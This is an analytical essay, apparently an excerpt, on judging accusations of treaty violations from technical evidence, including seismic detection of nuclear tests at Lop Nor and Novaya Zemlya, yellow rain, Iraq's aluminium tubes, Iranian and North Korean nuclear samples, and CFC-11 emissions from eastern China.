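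In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union ran the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The American team in Kazakhstan ran a cable down a hole near the device. The shock wave crushed the cable from the far end, and the team calculated the yield from how fast the cable shortened. Press reports put the on-site results for the Soviet explosion at roughly 115 to 120 kilotons. Distant seismic stations measured its magnitude at about 6.0, which the uncorrected Nevada formula converts to 370 kilotons.

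*Seismic Yield Determination of Soviet Underground Nuclear Explosions at the Shagan River Test Site* (Ringdal, Marshall and Alewine, 1992) used constants of 4.45 and 0.75 for the Kazakh site, which give a yield of 117 kilotons for magnitude 6.0. Seismologists already knew the result of the experiment by then, so the close match is not independent confirmation. But no plausible measurement error could explain the gap between about 117 and 370 kilotons.

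The experiment measured a single Soviet explosion, which provided a nearby test of known size to compare with the earlier ones. It supported a correction of about 0.4, which put the largest earlier tests at close to 150 kilotons. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990, with a new protocol that allowed on-site measurement of large tests. The seismic recordings had been good enough throughout, but analysts had overestimated the yields by applying one region's formula to another. A developer who moves a classifier from Fujian to Shandong makes the same kind of error.

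### The tremor under the Kara Sea

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations in northern Europe recorded a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. Russia had signed the comprehensive test ban the year before. US intelligence had noticed activity at the site that month, and early estimates of the tremor's location were imprecise enough to include the site. Before the end of August, US officials were telling reporters that the event looked like an explosion, and the United States had asked Russia to explain it. Russia answered that it was an earthquake.

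Much of the seismic data was available to university researchers, who soon located the tremor more accurately, beneath the Kara Sea about 130 kilometres from the test site. Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, compared its P-waves and S-waves with those of past nuclear explosions on the islands. The S-waves were much too strong for an explosion. Seismologists also found that a smaller tremor had occurred in about the same place roughly four hours after the first, which fits an earthquake and its aftershock.

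In November the CIA announced that an outside panel had concluded the event was almost certainly not nuclear and had nothing to do with the activity at the test site. The panel was more cautious about whether the seismic data alone could prove it was an earthquake, but most seismologists have since treated it as one.

The first suspicion rested on a tremor coinciding with activity at the Novaya Zemlya test site, but Arctic test sites are often busy in summer. If Novaya Zemlya shows such activity in half of all summer weeks, seeing it has a likelihood ratio of at most 2, because a tremor with another cause would coincide with it half the time. A more accurate estimate of the tremor's location mattered much more, because it placed the tremor under the seabed 130 kilometres from the site's tunnels, where a state has little reason to set off a secret explosion.

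The United States never issued a noncompliance finding based on this suspicion. Officials spoke to the press within two weeks of the tremor, but the formal review took until November.

### The charge against China

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US Under Secretary of State for arms control, accused China of secret nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020. In the speech, circulated as the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), he alleged that China had used decoupling to hide the tests from seismic stations and had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. The speech contained no measurements. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the test ban. Earlier compliance reports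 had expressed only concerns.

China's foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others. The pretext argument gave other governments a reason to want evidence before they took sides, although it has no bearing on whether China tested.

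The test ban organisation (CTBTO, 2026) responded on the day of the speech. It said its network "did not detect any event" resembling a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test, and that later, more detailed analyses had not changed this finding. It also said the network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more.

On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an Assistant Secretary of State, gave the first details that others could check, recorded in the Hudson Institute's *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty* (2026). He said the monitoring station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had picked up a magnitude 2.75 event near the Lop Nor test site at 09:18 Greenwich time. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. Yeaw said the signal matched neither an earthquake nor mine blasting, which usually involves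 many small charges fired in quick succession. He invited seismologists elsewhere to look at the data.

In a second statement that same day, the CTBTO said the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at 09:18. Both were far below 500 tonnes, and it was impossible to assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, but many readers probably took the first as clearing China. If the data were too weak to identify the cause, they couldn't rule out a small test either. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, had quoted the first statement to support their finding that seismic databases showed no sign of a test. The confusion comes partly from the word "detect", because a network can register shaking from a much smaller explosion than it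 can identify. By the Kazakh formula, a 500-ton explosion would register about magnitude 4.2, with about 30 times the ground motion of a magnitude 2.75 event.

In Geneva on 23 February, Yeaw used weaker language than he had at the Hudson Institute, where he had said it was "pretty obvious from the seismic graphs" that the test had produced a nuclear yield. The Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes him as calling the event "a probable explosion", based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes.

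### What the recording can show

A seismic recording cannot show that an explosion was nuclear, because chemical explosives and a small nuclear device can produce almost the same waves. This similarity is why the United States can use chemical charges in its Nevada experiments. To conclude from the Makanchi recording that China conducted a banned test, an analyst has to establish that the source was an explosion, that it was nuclear, and that it took place at a Chinese test site. *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (Stone, 2026) quotes Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst who found nothing in the published information that uniquely supported any of these conclusions. Wright added that a chemical explosion of only a few tons could have caused the shaking.

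The evidence is strongest for an explosion of some kind. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, independently detected the 09:18 signal. Liang reports that the P-waves were strong compared with the S-waves, which can be a sign of an explosion. But NORSAR warned that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially in observations from a single good station. An earthquake sends out strong S-waves in some directions and weak ones in others, so a single station may lie where they are weak. NORSAR also could not locate the event precisely, and concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

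Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, told Brumfiel (2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*) that the signal was weak and that a natural cause remained possible. The P/S comparison can work at Makanchi's distance from Lop Nor, about 720 kilometres. According to the Seismological Society of America, a group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used it at distances of 200 to 1,500 kilometres to separate North Korea's 2017 test from the collapse and small earthquakes that followed. But the North Korean explosion was far larger than the alleged Chinese one, and many stations recorded it clearly.

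A later tremor near Lop Nor was also easier to classify because of its size. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) examines a magnitude 4.8 event close to the test site that shook the ground about 100 times as strongly as the 2020 one. Recordings from several places in central Asia resembled those of earlier earthquakes more than those of past nuclear tests.

The strength of the evidence from Makanchi is hard to quantify. When Hong and colleagues tested their Fujian-trained network in Shandong, its "explosion" verdicts had a likelihood ratio of about 6. If the comparison at Makanchi were about as reliable, it would raise the probability that the event was an explosion rather than an earthquake from 50 percent to 86 percent, or from 1 percent to 6 percent, depending on the initial estimate. These probabilities are for any explosion, whether or not it was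 nuclear.

The CTBTO's second event is another difficulty for the American account, since Yeaw described a single explosion and did not explain a second event. Stone says two jolts so close together could be an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity, or simply earthquakes. The coordinates the CTBTO published are about 60 kilometres apart. If they were accurate, one jolt couldn't be the collapse of a cavity created by the other. Both points are also very roughly 100 kilometres from the areas where China tested in the past. With signals this faint, however, either location could be wrong by tens of kilometres, so the coordinates can't establish whether the events happened at the test site.

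Satellite images didn't help. Rodgers and Bermudez compared pictures of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. But a test in an existing tunnel might leave no visible trace, and China could have used another part of the site. The images would probably look the same whether or not China had tested, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

### What a cavity would change

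A magnitude of 2.75 gives only a very rough idea of an explosion's yield. The formulas from the Soviet dispute put it at 5.4 tons with the Kazakh constants and 36 tons with the Nevada constants. Both formulas come from explosions thousands of times larger, so these estimates are rough, but they are close to what experts have suggested. Dando thought a test might have had a yield of tens of tons. *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (Ford, 2026) reports that Yeaw gave a figure of 10 tons for a nuclear device packed tightly into hard rock, or 5 tons for conventional explosives.

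Decoupling makes the range much wider, because most of the energy goes into raising the gas pressure in the chamber. The decoupling factor is how many times smaller this makes the explosion appear. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which gives a record factor of 70, in a salt dome, and an expected factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock. Kitov gives only 5 to 10 for tunnel-shaped cavities, based on tests with chemical explosives. The table multiplies the apparent yields by some of these factors.

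| Apparent yield | Tunnel-shaped cavity (10) | Good cavity in rock (40) | Salt-dome record (70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 tons (Kazakh constants) | 54 tons | 220 tons | 380 tons |
| 10 tons (figure Ford attributes to Yeaw) | 100 tons | 400 tons | 700 tons |
| 36 tons (Nevada constants) | 360 tons | 1,400 tons | 2,500 tons |

The last column probably doesn't apply to Lop Nor. Rodgers and Bermudez call the site suitable for decoupling because it is built into a salt lake, but Liang notes that China's past tests there were in granite or other rock. Even without that column, the same recording is consistent with a yield anywhere from about 5 to 1,400 tons. Yeaw acknowledged that nobody can determine the yield from the magnitude if China used a cavity.

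A cavity could explain how a test in the hundreds of tons produced such a small tremor. But it could explain almost any other small tremor near the site just as well, and the recording contains no separate evidence of a cavity. An accuser needs other evidence that the cavity existed, such as images of its excavation or an intercepted conversation. Detecting radioactive gas would be better still, and Kitov points out that vaporised rock can seep to the surface through cracks. Stone reports that US officials had not revealed whether they had any such evidence for the 2020 event.

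### Why this tremor?

The United States hasn't disclosed how its analysts found the tremor. They may have had intelligence that China planned a test at a certain time and then looked for a signal, or they may have searched years of recordings near Lop Nor and picked out the event that looked most like an explosion. The same recording is much stronger evidence in the first case.

Kitov's re-search of the monitoring data gives a rough idea of how much stronger a match is when the intelligence names the minute rather than only the day. It found about ten candidate events a day in an area of some 580,000 square kilometres around Lop Nor. If these were spread evenly, about one every two days would fall within 100 kilometres of the test site. The chance of an innocent tremor near the site on any given day would then be about 40 percent, so a match with the day alone would mean little. A match to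 the minute would be striking, because the chance of an innocent tremor in any given minute would be about 1 in 2,700. The true rate near the site could be quite different, since the events aren't spread evenly and some may not be real.

Ford, who once held DiNanno's present post and had DiNanno reporting to him, thinks intelligence played a large part. He points out that US officials knew about preparations for larger tests and spoke of "tests" in the plural, and that one small tremor could not explain either. He considers the charge highly credible. His inference about the sources is reasonable, though he has a stake in the matter because he supports small American tests of the same kind. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, notes that members of Congress with access to the intelligence had not disputed the charge, and takes this as a sign that the agencies were confident. This is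 weaker evidence, because legislators may have many reasons to keep quiet about secret material.

At the Hudson Institute, a Japanese reporter asked Yeaw whether the conclusion rested more on circumstantial evidence than on intelligence. Yeaw repeated the time, date and magnitude and declined to add anything. Outsiders can therefore judge the charge only on the seismic evidence, which may be the weakest part of the American case.

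In a column published by the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), newspaper columnist Lori Dengler offered another explanation for the delay of more than five years, guessing that artificial intelligence was one reason the event had resurfaced. Yeaw described comparing the event with past explosions and earthquakes, a method that seismologists have used for decades without trained models.

### Searching three days again

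Kitov's study was a search for smaller events than the CTBTO normally reports. The organisation's standard detector responds to a sudden increase in the strength of the shaking, whatever its shape. Kitov's method, waveform cross-correlation, detects signals shaped like the recording of an earlier event, called a template. Under ideal conditions, it can reveal a signal about a tenth as strong as the noise around it. The method is pattern matching and uses no trained model.

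Kitov took 76 templates from the CTBTO's bulletin and searched 21, 22 and 23 June 2020. He searched all three days because the news reports he had seen gave only a date, and he didn't know its time zone. He set the threshold so low that each station could produce a detection every minute. At that rate, a station has a 1 in 15 chance of producing a detection within two seconds of any given moment by accident. The program therefore accepted an event only if enough stations had detections at the right times, and it gave more weight to stations that usually pick up events from the area.

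It found 30 candidate events: 12 on 21 June, 12 on 22 June and 6 on 23 June. The official bulletin listed only one event for the same area and period, a magnitude 3.9 tremor at 10:38 on 22 June, which Kitov considers too strong for a hidden test. Rodgers and Bermudez found what seems to be the same tremor in a US database and ruled it out because it was about 200 kilometres from the site. No analyst has reviewed the 30 candidates, so some may be accidental matches.

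Twenty of the 30 events occurred between 06:00 and 15:00, and only one between midnight and 06:00. Earthquakes aren't more common during working hours, so Kitov suspects that most of the events came from open-pit mines and other industry. If the times are in Greenwich time, as in the CTBTO's bulletins, the American event at 09:18 falls within the busier period. That makes an industrial blast only somewhat more plausible, because nuclear tests also tend to take place by day.

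Kitov doesn't report whether the 09:18 event is among the 12 candidates for 22 June, and the search could easily have missed a test. For stations within a few hundred kilometres, a template works only if it comes from within several kilometres of the new event. Kitov chose the templates from a grid with points 1.5 degrees (well over 100 kilometres) apart, which leaves large gaps. China's last acknowledged nuclear test was in 1996 and the bulletin entries he used apparently begin in 2003, so none of the templates comes from a Chinese nuclear test.

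The method works much better where suitable templates exist. *Remote monitoring of weak aftershock activity with waveform cross correlation* (2016) reports that comparison with previous explosions can detect almost any event of magnitude 2 or more at North Korea's test site. The researchers used this comparison to find an aftershock, about two days after the test of 9 September 2016, that routine processing had missed. Liang cites a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin, which estimates that templates from known test sites could reveal explosions of a few tons or less. Recordings of China's past tests could help at Lop Nor, provided a new test took place near an old one.

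Lowering the threshold also brings in far more events that are not nuclear tests. In most regions, the number of earthquakes grows about tenfold for each one-unit drop in magnitude. Kitov estimates that the official bulletin for the area is complete down to about magnitude 4. Lowering the threshold from 4 to 2.75 should multiply the number of earthquakes by about 18, and it adds mine blasts, most of which are too small to appear in the bulletin.

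Ten candidates a day would be about 3,650 a year. If all were real, half of them earthquakes and half mine blasts, a classifier that recognised every blast and mistook only 3 percent of the earthquakes for explosions would label about 1,880 events a year as explosions. Nearly all of those labels would be correct, even though there had been no nuclear tests. As detection of small events improves, the analyst's main task therefore becomes finding out who set off each explosion and why, rather than telling explosions from earthquakes.

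Yeaw argues that the signal came from one charge, not a string of mining charges. If the recording is clear enough to show the difference, that would rule out many mine blasts, but not a single large charge used for construction or to dispose of old munitions. The US compliance report of June 2020 described extensive excavation at Lop Nor itself at the time, and tunnellers use explosives, although usually in smaller amounts and in sequence.

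### The recordings China has not released

The CTBTO can't take the matter further while the treaty is not in force. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026) point out in *Nuclear Testing* that the years since 2020 also complicate the matter. Rudaw reported that in April 2026 the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, acknowledged that it was "way less confident" about explosions below 500 tonnes. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira expected the non-aligned states to refuse to criticise China based on US claims alone.

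China probably has the best evidence. Its earthquake administration runs a large network of seismometers, whose data are mostly closed to foreigners. Paul Richards, who had helped identify the Kara Sea earthquake in 1997, told Stone that Chinese seismologists "surely have such data sets" and suggested encouraging China to point others to them. Data from stations on several sides of the event could show whether the S-waves were weak in every direction, as with an explosion, or only towards Makanchi. They could also locate the event much more precisely and show whether it was in fact two events.

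China has denied the charge without commenting on the tremors. SWP (2026), a German research institute, considers the seismic evidence inconclusive but finds that China has offered no convincing explanation, and it advises Germany to take a possible violation seriously. China's silence about the tremors is weak evidence of guilt because China generally reveals little about Lop Nor. According to Yeaw, it has also refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nor as the United States allows near its Nevada site. If China would probably have kept quiet whether or not it had tested, its silence has a likelihood ratio only a little above 1.

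The United States could release more as well. It has published a time, a station and a magnitude, but not the comparison with past events that led it to call the tremor a probable explosion. Publishing that comparison would reveal much less than publishing an intercepted conversation or a spy satellite's image, because other seismologists may have records of the same earthquakes and explosions. If China answered with its own recordings, foreign scientists could partly check them for tampering. The same Chinese stations should have picked up the magnitude 3.9 tremor 80 minutes later, and scientists could compare those recordings with the ones the CTBTO's network made independently.

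## How did other charges based on technical evidence turn out?

The five cases below rest on chemistry, physics and intelligence analysis, and none involved machine learning. Unlike seismic waves, leaves, metal tubes and dust don't reach other countries on their own, so other governments often had to rely on whoever held the samples. The evidence failed in two cases, against the Soviet Union in the "yellow rain" affair and against Iraq over its aluminium tubes. Iran explained part of the evidence against it. The evidence held up in the other two cases, against North Korea in 1992 and against illegal producers of a banned refrigerant in China.

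### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US Secretary of State, accused Soviet-backed forces of using fungal toxins as weapons in Laos and Cambodia. The Biological Weapons Convention bans toxin weapons as well as germs. Haig and his successor, George Shultz, listed about 400 alleged attacks in two reports. Their evidence was refugees' accounts, leaves and bark with yellow spots that refugees had handed in, and laboratory tests that had found trichothecenes, which are poisons that certain moulds produce.

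Meselson and Robinson reconstruct the investigation from declassified telegrams in *The Yellow Rain Affair* (2007). Both were prominent critics of the charge, but they give enough numbers for readers to check much of their argument.

Nearly all of the positive results came from one laboratory, at the University of Minnesota. Its highest reading was 143 parts per million of a toxin called T-2, in yellow material that a plane had supposedly sprayed in March 1981. A US Army laboratory and Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down tested portions of the same sample. Neither found any T-2, though both should have been able to detect a few parts per million. The Army laboratory also tested 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks and found no trichothecenes, the group of toxins that includes T-2. If those samples were typical, the rule of three puts the share that contained detectable toxin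 below about 1.2 percent. Swedish and French defence laboratories found none either.

The blood tests were no better. The Minnesota laboratory reported toxins in nearly 40 percent of about 80 blood and urine samples from alleged victims. In 1987 a US military intelligence report listed the laboratory's results for 146 controls, of whom 24, or 16 percent, also tested positive. If the two groups are comparable, a positive test had a likelihood ratio of only about 2.4. Even that may overstate the tests' value. When US Army researchers injected monkeys with T-2, one of the toxins, its breakdown product was a useful sign of poisoning for only about six hours, whereas investigators took the alleged victims' samples weeks after the alleged attacks. The Minnesota laboratory had also worked with large amounts of the same toxins for years, so traces left on its equipment could have contaminated the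 samples.

In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down looked at a yellow rain sample under a microscope and saw mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries eventually found the same in at least 100 samples. By November US officials were saying that the attackers had added pollen so that victims would inhale the poison. Sharon Watson, the intelligence analyst who had first suggested trichothecenes, called it a "clever, clever mixture". The officials had made the unexpected pollen part of their charge without asking whether it was evidence against it.

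The pollen came from plants common in South-East Asia, and no two spots contained the same mix, even on a single leaf. The grains in one closely examined sample were hollow, as pollen is after a bee has digested it. In March 1984 Meselson and two bee experts watched wild honeybees in Thailand drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. The bees flew too high for people below to see them easily. Villagers in the Chinese province of Jiangsu had mistaken such showers for poison in 1976. Chinese scientists published the correct explanation a year later, but Western investigators didn't learn of it until 1983.

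The refugees' accounts had seemed to confirm the laboratory results, but interpreters for an early US Army team had selected only people who said they had witnessed an attack. From November 1983, a joint State and Defense department team reinterviewed witnesses and questioned others who had been nearby. One man who had claimed he saw attacks "with his own eyes" now said he had only heard about them. After two years, the team told Washington that the information on the Hmong, the highland people who had reported most of the attacks in Laos, was too incomplete or implausible to support a conclusion. The government never publicly acknowledged this.

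According to Tucker (2001), defenders of the charge argue that the toxins occurred in such high concentrations and unusual mixtures that they could not be natural. The CIA pointed out in an internal document that only two of the five environmental samples with toxins contained pollen, so bees could not explain the other three. Military analysts argued that the toxins had decayed before other laboratories tested for them, and that attacks had largely stopped by the time the joint team arrived. Rebecca Katz, another scholar of the affair, argues that lethal chemical warfare took place in Laos and Cambodia whether or not it involved trichothecenes.

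The CIA's point is fair, because bee droppings explain the spots and not the toxins. But laboratory contamination could explain the toxins with or without pollen. Critics have also suggested that the toxins were natural, and according to Distillations, a history of science magazine, Meselson's team found that toxin levels were not significantly higher on spotted leaves than on other plants in the region. This is hard to reconcile with the Army's 251 clean samples, unless the natural levels were too low for its instruments to detect. As for decay, Meselson and Robinson say that pure T-2 is stable and that they know of no experiment in which it broke down under the storage conditions used. Katz's broader claim is harder to refute, but it isn't the charge Haig made, and nobody ever recovered a chemical munition.

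The bee explanation took about two and a half years to establish. The US government was still repeating the charge in its 1987 compliance report, and Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987) complained about this in *Yellow Rain* that autumn. The government had not withdrawn the charge by 2001.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In early 2001 US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 tubes of a very hard aluminium alloy from Hong Kong, according to *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence*, a New York Times investigation. Nobody seriously disputed the tubes' material or size. The alloy is strong enough for the rotors of centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium gas by spinning it to raise the share of the isotope that a bomb needs. It is also suitable for the bodies of small artillery rockets.

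By May 2001 the US government's leading centrifuge specialists, at the Department of Energy, had found that the tubes matched those Iraq had used for years in an 81-millimetre rocket. The walls were much thicker than a centrifuge rotor needs, so Iraq would have had to machine every tube again. CIA analysts answered that the tubes were stronger and more precisely made than an ordinary rocket required.

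The analysts who asked whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge were considering only half of the likelihood ratio. They also had to ask how likely Iraq was to order these tubes if it wanted rockets. Suppose, using invented figures, that a state with this rocket would order such tubes 80 percent of the time and a state building centrifuges would do so 10 percent of the time. The order would then be eight times as likely from the state with the rocket, so it would favour rockets even though the tubes could, with enough work, have been used in centrifuges.

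Public statements about the tubes said less about the specialists' dissent than the classified assessment did. In October 2002 the intelligence agencies' classified National Intelligence Estimate recorded dissents on the tubes from the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau. The unclassified version said only that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, and did not reveal that these included the government's centrifuge experts. A month earlier Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had told a television audience that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". When Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the UN Security Council in February 2003, he acknowledged a disagreement but said that most US experts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, a count that gave equal weight to people who had built centrifuges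 and people who had not.

The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that officials played down the dissent on the tubes. It adds that some later intelligence reports omitted a similar State Department dissent about whether Iraq had sought uranium in Africa.

Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. IAEA inspectors, who had returned to Iraq in November 2002, examined the rocket programme and its purchasing records. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of any other purpose, but the United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. In July 2004 the US Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the information available before the war had pointed to rockets. The Energy Department had reached the right answer within months, but the rest of the government took three years to accept it. *Senate Committee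 Completes Iraq Intel Probe* (Crail, 2008) reports that a later part of the Senate inquiry compared officials' speeches with the intelligence and found that the intelligence did not support several of their specific claims about Iraqi weapons.

### Uranium particles in Iran

In 2003 IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces at Iran's new enrichment plant at Natanz and at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. Laboratories correctly detected microscopic particles of enriched uranium, some of it highly enriched, that matched nothing Iran had declared. According to the Associated Press' *Nuclear agency tests support Iranian claims*, the United States inferred that Iran had made the material itself. The trade journal Nuclear Engineering International calls the particles a keystone of the US case that Iran was developing a nuclear weapon.

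Iran answered that the particles had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts. This was plausible, but Iran's record made it hard to trust. In February 2003 it had told the agency that its centrifuge programme was home-grown, which the new explanation contradicted. It had also refused to allow sampling at Kalaye, and by the time it allowed it in August, it had made what the agency called "considerable modification" to the site (Arms Control Association).

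Analysts can tell from a particle what material touched a surface, but not who enriched it or in which country. To test Iran's explanation, the agency needed samples from Pakistan, the equipment's earlier owner, which had its own reasons for secrecy. The parts had reached Iran through a smuggling network. Pakistan handed over centrifuge components in May 2005, and the agency finished analysing swipes from them in early August. The Director General wrote in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) that the results tended "on balance" to support a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched particles.

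Scientists from the United States, France, Japan, Britain and Russia had spent nine months reviewing the agency's data. According to a press report quoted in Lewis's *IAEA Clears Iran on HEU*, they definitively matched the particles to the Pakistani equipment. This was especially convincing because the group included Americans, whose government had alleged the opposite. In early 2006, however, the agency was still investigating the low-enriched particles and a few of the highly enriched ones (IAEA 2006).

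Explaining most of the particles took two years, but suspicions of Iran were partly right. In October 2003, after months of denying that it had used any nuclear material at Kalaye, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas in 1999 and 2002. It had blamed leaky valves for the missing 1.9 kilograms of gas. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) lists these tests among many breaches, along with secret laser enrichment and the separation of a little plutonium. It also records that the agency had so far found no evidence of a link to a weapons programme.

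A government would have been right to say in 2003 that Iran had undeclared enriched uranium particles and had not explained them, but wrong, as far as anyone has since been able to show, to say that Iran had made highly enriched uranium. Iran's many lies made its explanation for the particles less believable, but the explanation was largely true.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea declared its nuclear material to the IAEA in May 1992. It said it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb, from spent reactor fuel in a single campaign in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the glove boxes where technicians had handled the purified metal. The agency's laboratory in Austria and affiliated laboratories in Europe and the United States analysed the samples (Albright, 1994, *North Korean Plutonium Production*).

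One test worked like a clock. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 every 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the clock starts at zero. After t years, ignoring the very slow decay of the americium itself, the ratio of the two is

americium-241 / plutonium-241 = 2^(t / 14.3) − 1

By mid-1992, plutonium separated in 1991 should have contained about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 of plutonium-241, plutonium separated in 1990 about 10, and plutonium separated in 1989 about 16. If North Korea had separated all of its plutonium in 1990, as it claimed, every sample should have been close to 10. The agency's results instead suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

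Dating plutonium by its americium content can give the wrong age. If technicians fail to remove all the americium, the plutonium looks older than it is, and if they purify it a second time, it looks younger. In 2005, when the agency found that some of Iran's plutonium was younger than declared, Iran said it had purified the solutions again in 1995 and 1998. A date that doesn't match a state's declaration is therefore a reason to ask more questions, but it doesn't by itself prove secret production.

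But a second test supported the same conclusion. If the plutonium and the waste had come from the same fuel, they should have contained plutonium isotopes in the same proportions, but they did not. An IAEA official compared this to being given one red glove and one green glove, which meant that another of each was missing. The agency also calculated that the fuel had spent longer in the reactor, or run at higher power, than North Korea claimed.

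North Korea replied that waste from an experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the agency had not allowed for uneven irradiation of the fuel. Albright reports that some US and IAEA officials thought these claims could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the glove-box measurements. North Korea offered few operating records to support its account.

American satellite photographs appeared to show two hidden waste sites, including a building with its lower storey buried under earth. Waste there could have shown how much fuel North Korea had processed. The agency's inspectors had visited the building in September 1992, before they knew about the photographs, and had seen only one storey. When the agency asked to return and take samples, North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and that the agency was using information from a third party.

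On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection. North Korea announced in March that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the Board found it in noncompliance, about nine months after the first inconsistencies appeared. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) bases this finding on North Korea's refusal to allow access. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that North Korea had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. It did not say that any diversion had happened, or how much plutonium was missing. Blix's staff had told North Korea that they could not rule out "grams or kilograms" of undeclared plutonium.

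That restraint proved wise. US intelligence went further and judged that North Korea had enough plutonium for one or possibly two bombs, though the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. Around 2008 North Korea handed over thousands of pages of reactor records. US officials and Albright said a first review found no sign that it had secretly extracted plutonium before 1992. Lewis, in *North Korean Reprocessing Campaigns*, thinks the true amount from the disputed period could be anywhere from about 90 grams to 9 kilograms and may never be known. The samples were good evidence that the declaration was wrong or incomplete, but much weaker evidence that North Korea had a bomb.

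### CFC-11 over eastern China

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used in refrigeration and to make insulating foam. It destroys ozone, and under the Montreal Protocol all countries agreed to end nearly all production by 2010. Scientists measure how much of it remains in the air at stations around the world. They can work out total emissions from these readings because the gas mixes through the atmosphere and breaks down slowly, at a rate they know fairly well:

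emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount that breaks down

To illustrate with round numbers, suppose the air holds 5 million tonnes of the gas and 2 percent of it, or 100,000 tonnes, breaks down each year. If the total falls by 50,000 tonnes in a year, emissions must have been 50,000 tonnes. If it falls by only 40,000 tonnes, emissions must have been 60,000 tonnes.

In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the decline in CFC-11 had slowed and that emissions had risen since about 2012. An obvious innocent explanation was leakage from old foam and cooling equipment, which still contain large amounts of CFC-11 and release it over decades. Scientists call this stored gas the bank. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* examines how much could still come from this source. Slower breakdown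 in the upper atmosphere could also have produced part of the apparent rise.

A global total can't show which country the emissions came from, so an international team used frequent measurements at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where the wind sometimes brings air from eastern China. For each reading, a computer model traced where the air had been over the previous days and calculated how much a source in each area would have added. The team then searched for the map of emissions that best reproduced thousands of readings. This method, called inverse modelling, is statistical inference with a physical model of the winds, and it uses no trained classifier.

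Results from an atmospheric model, published in May 2019, attributed 40 to 60 percent or more of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces, according to *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*, by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. The year before, the agency's investigators had found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by foam makers in China, and the foam industry is concentrated in the areas the model identified. Chinese authorities also found and closed some illegal production facilities.

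Emissions from eastern China then fell. Later estimates put them at about 7,200 tonnes a year from 2008 to 2012, roughly 15,000 from 2014 to 2017, and 5,000 in 2019. The drop was about 10,000 tonnes, with a standard error of 3,000, so it is unlikely to be random error. It is also strong evidence against the innocent explanation, that the gas was leaking from old foam, because factory inspections wouldn't suddenly stop such leaks. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, had also been higher than expected after 2013. They fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did, as would happen if factories stopped making CFC-11 and it kept leaking from their products for a while.

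This inference succeeded partly because researchers could check it at every step. The two stations belonged to different organisations. Four research groups made separate estimates using two models of the winds and a range of assumptions about where the emissions were. They also checked that the stations had been about equally sensitive to eastern China throughout, since a change in the winds could otherwise have looked like a change in emissions. The measurements are public, so a government that doubted the result could have run its own analysis. The four estimates used the same readings, so they were not fully independent, but the evidence from the factory visits did not depend on the readings or the models.

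The stations cover little of western China and none of many other regions, so nobody has fully explained the rest of the increase. The treaty also limits production and use, not emissions, so an air sample alone can't prove a breach. This problem is clearer with carbon tetrachloride. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* reports that eastern China was still releasing about 7,600 tonnes of it a year in that period. The treaty permits its use as a raw material for other chemicals, so some of those emissions may come from lawful factories.

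### What separates the cases

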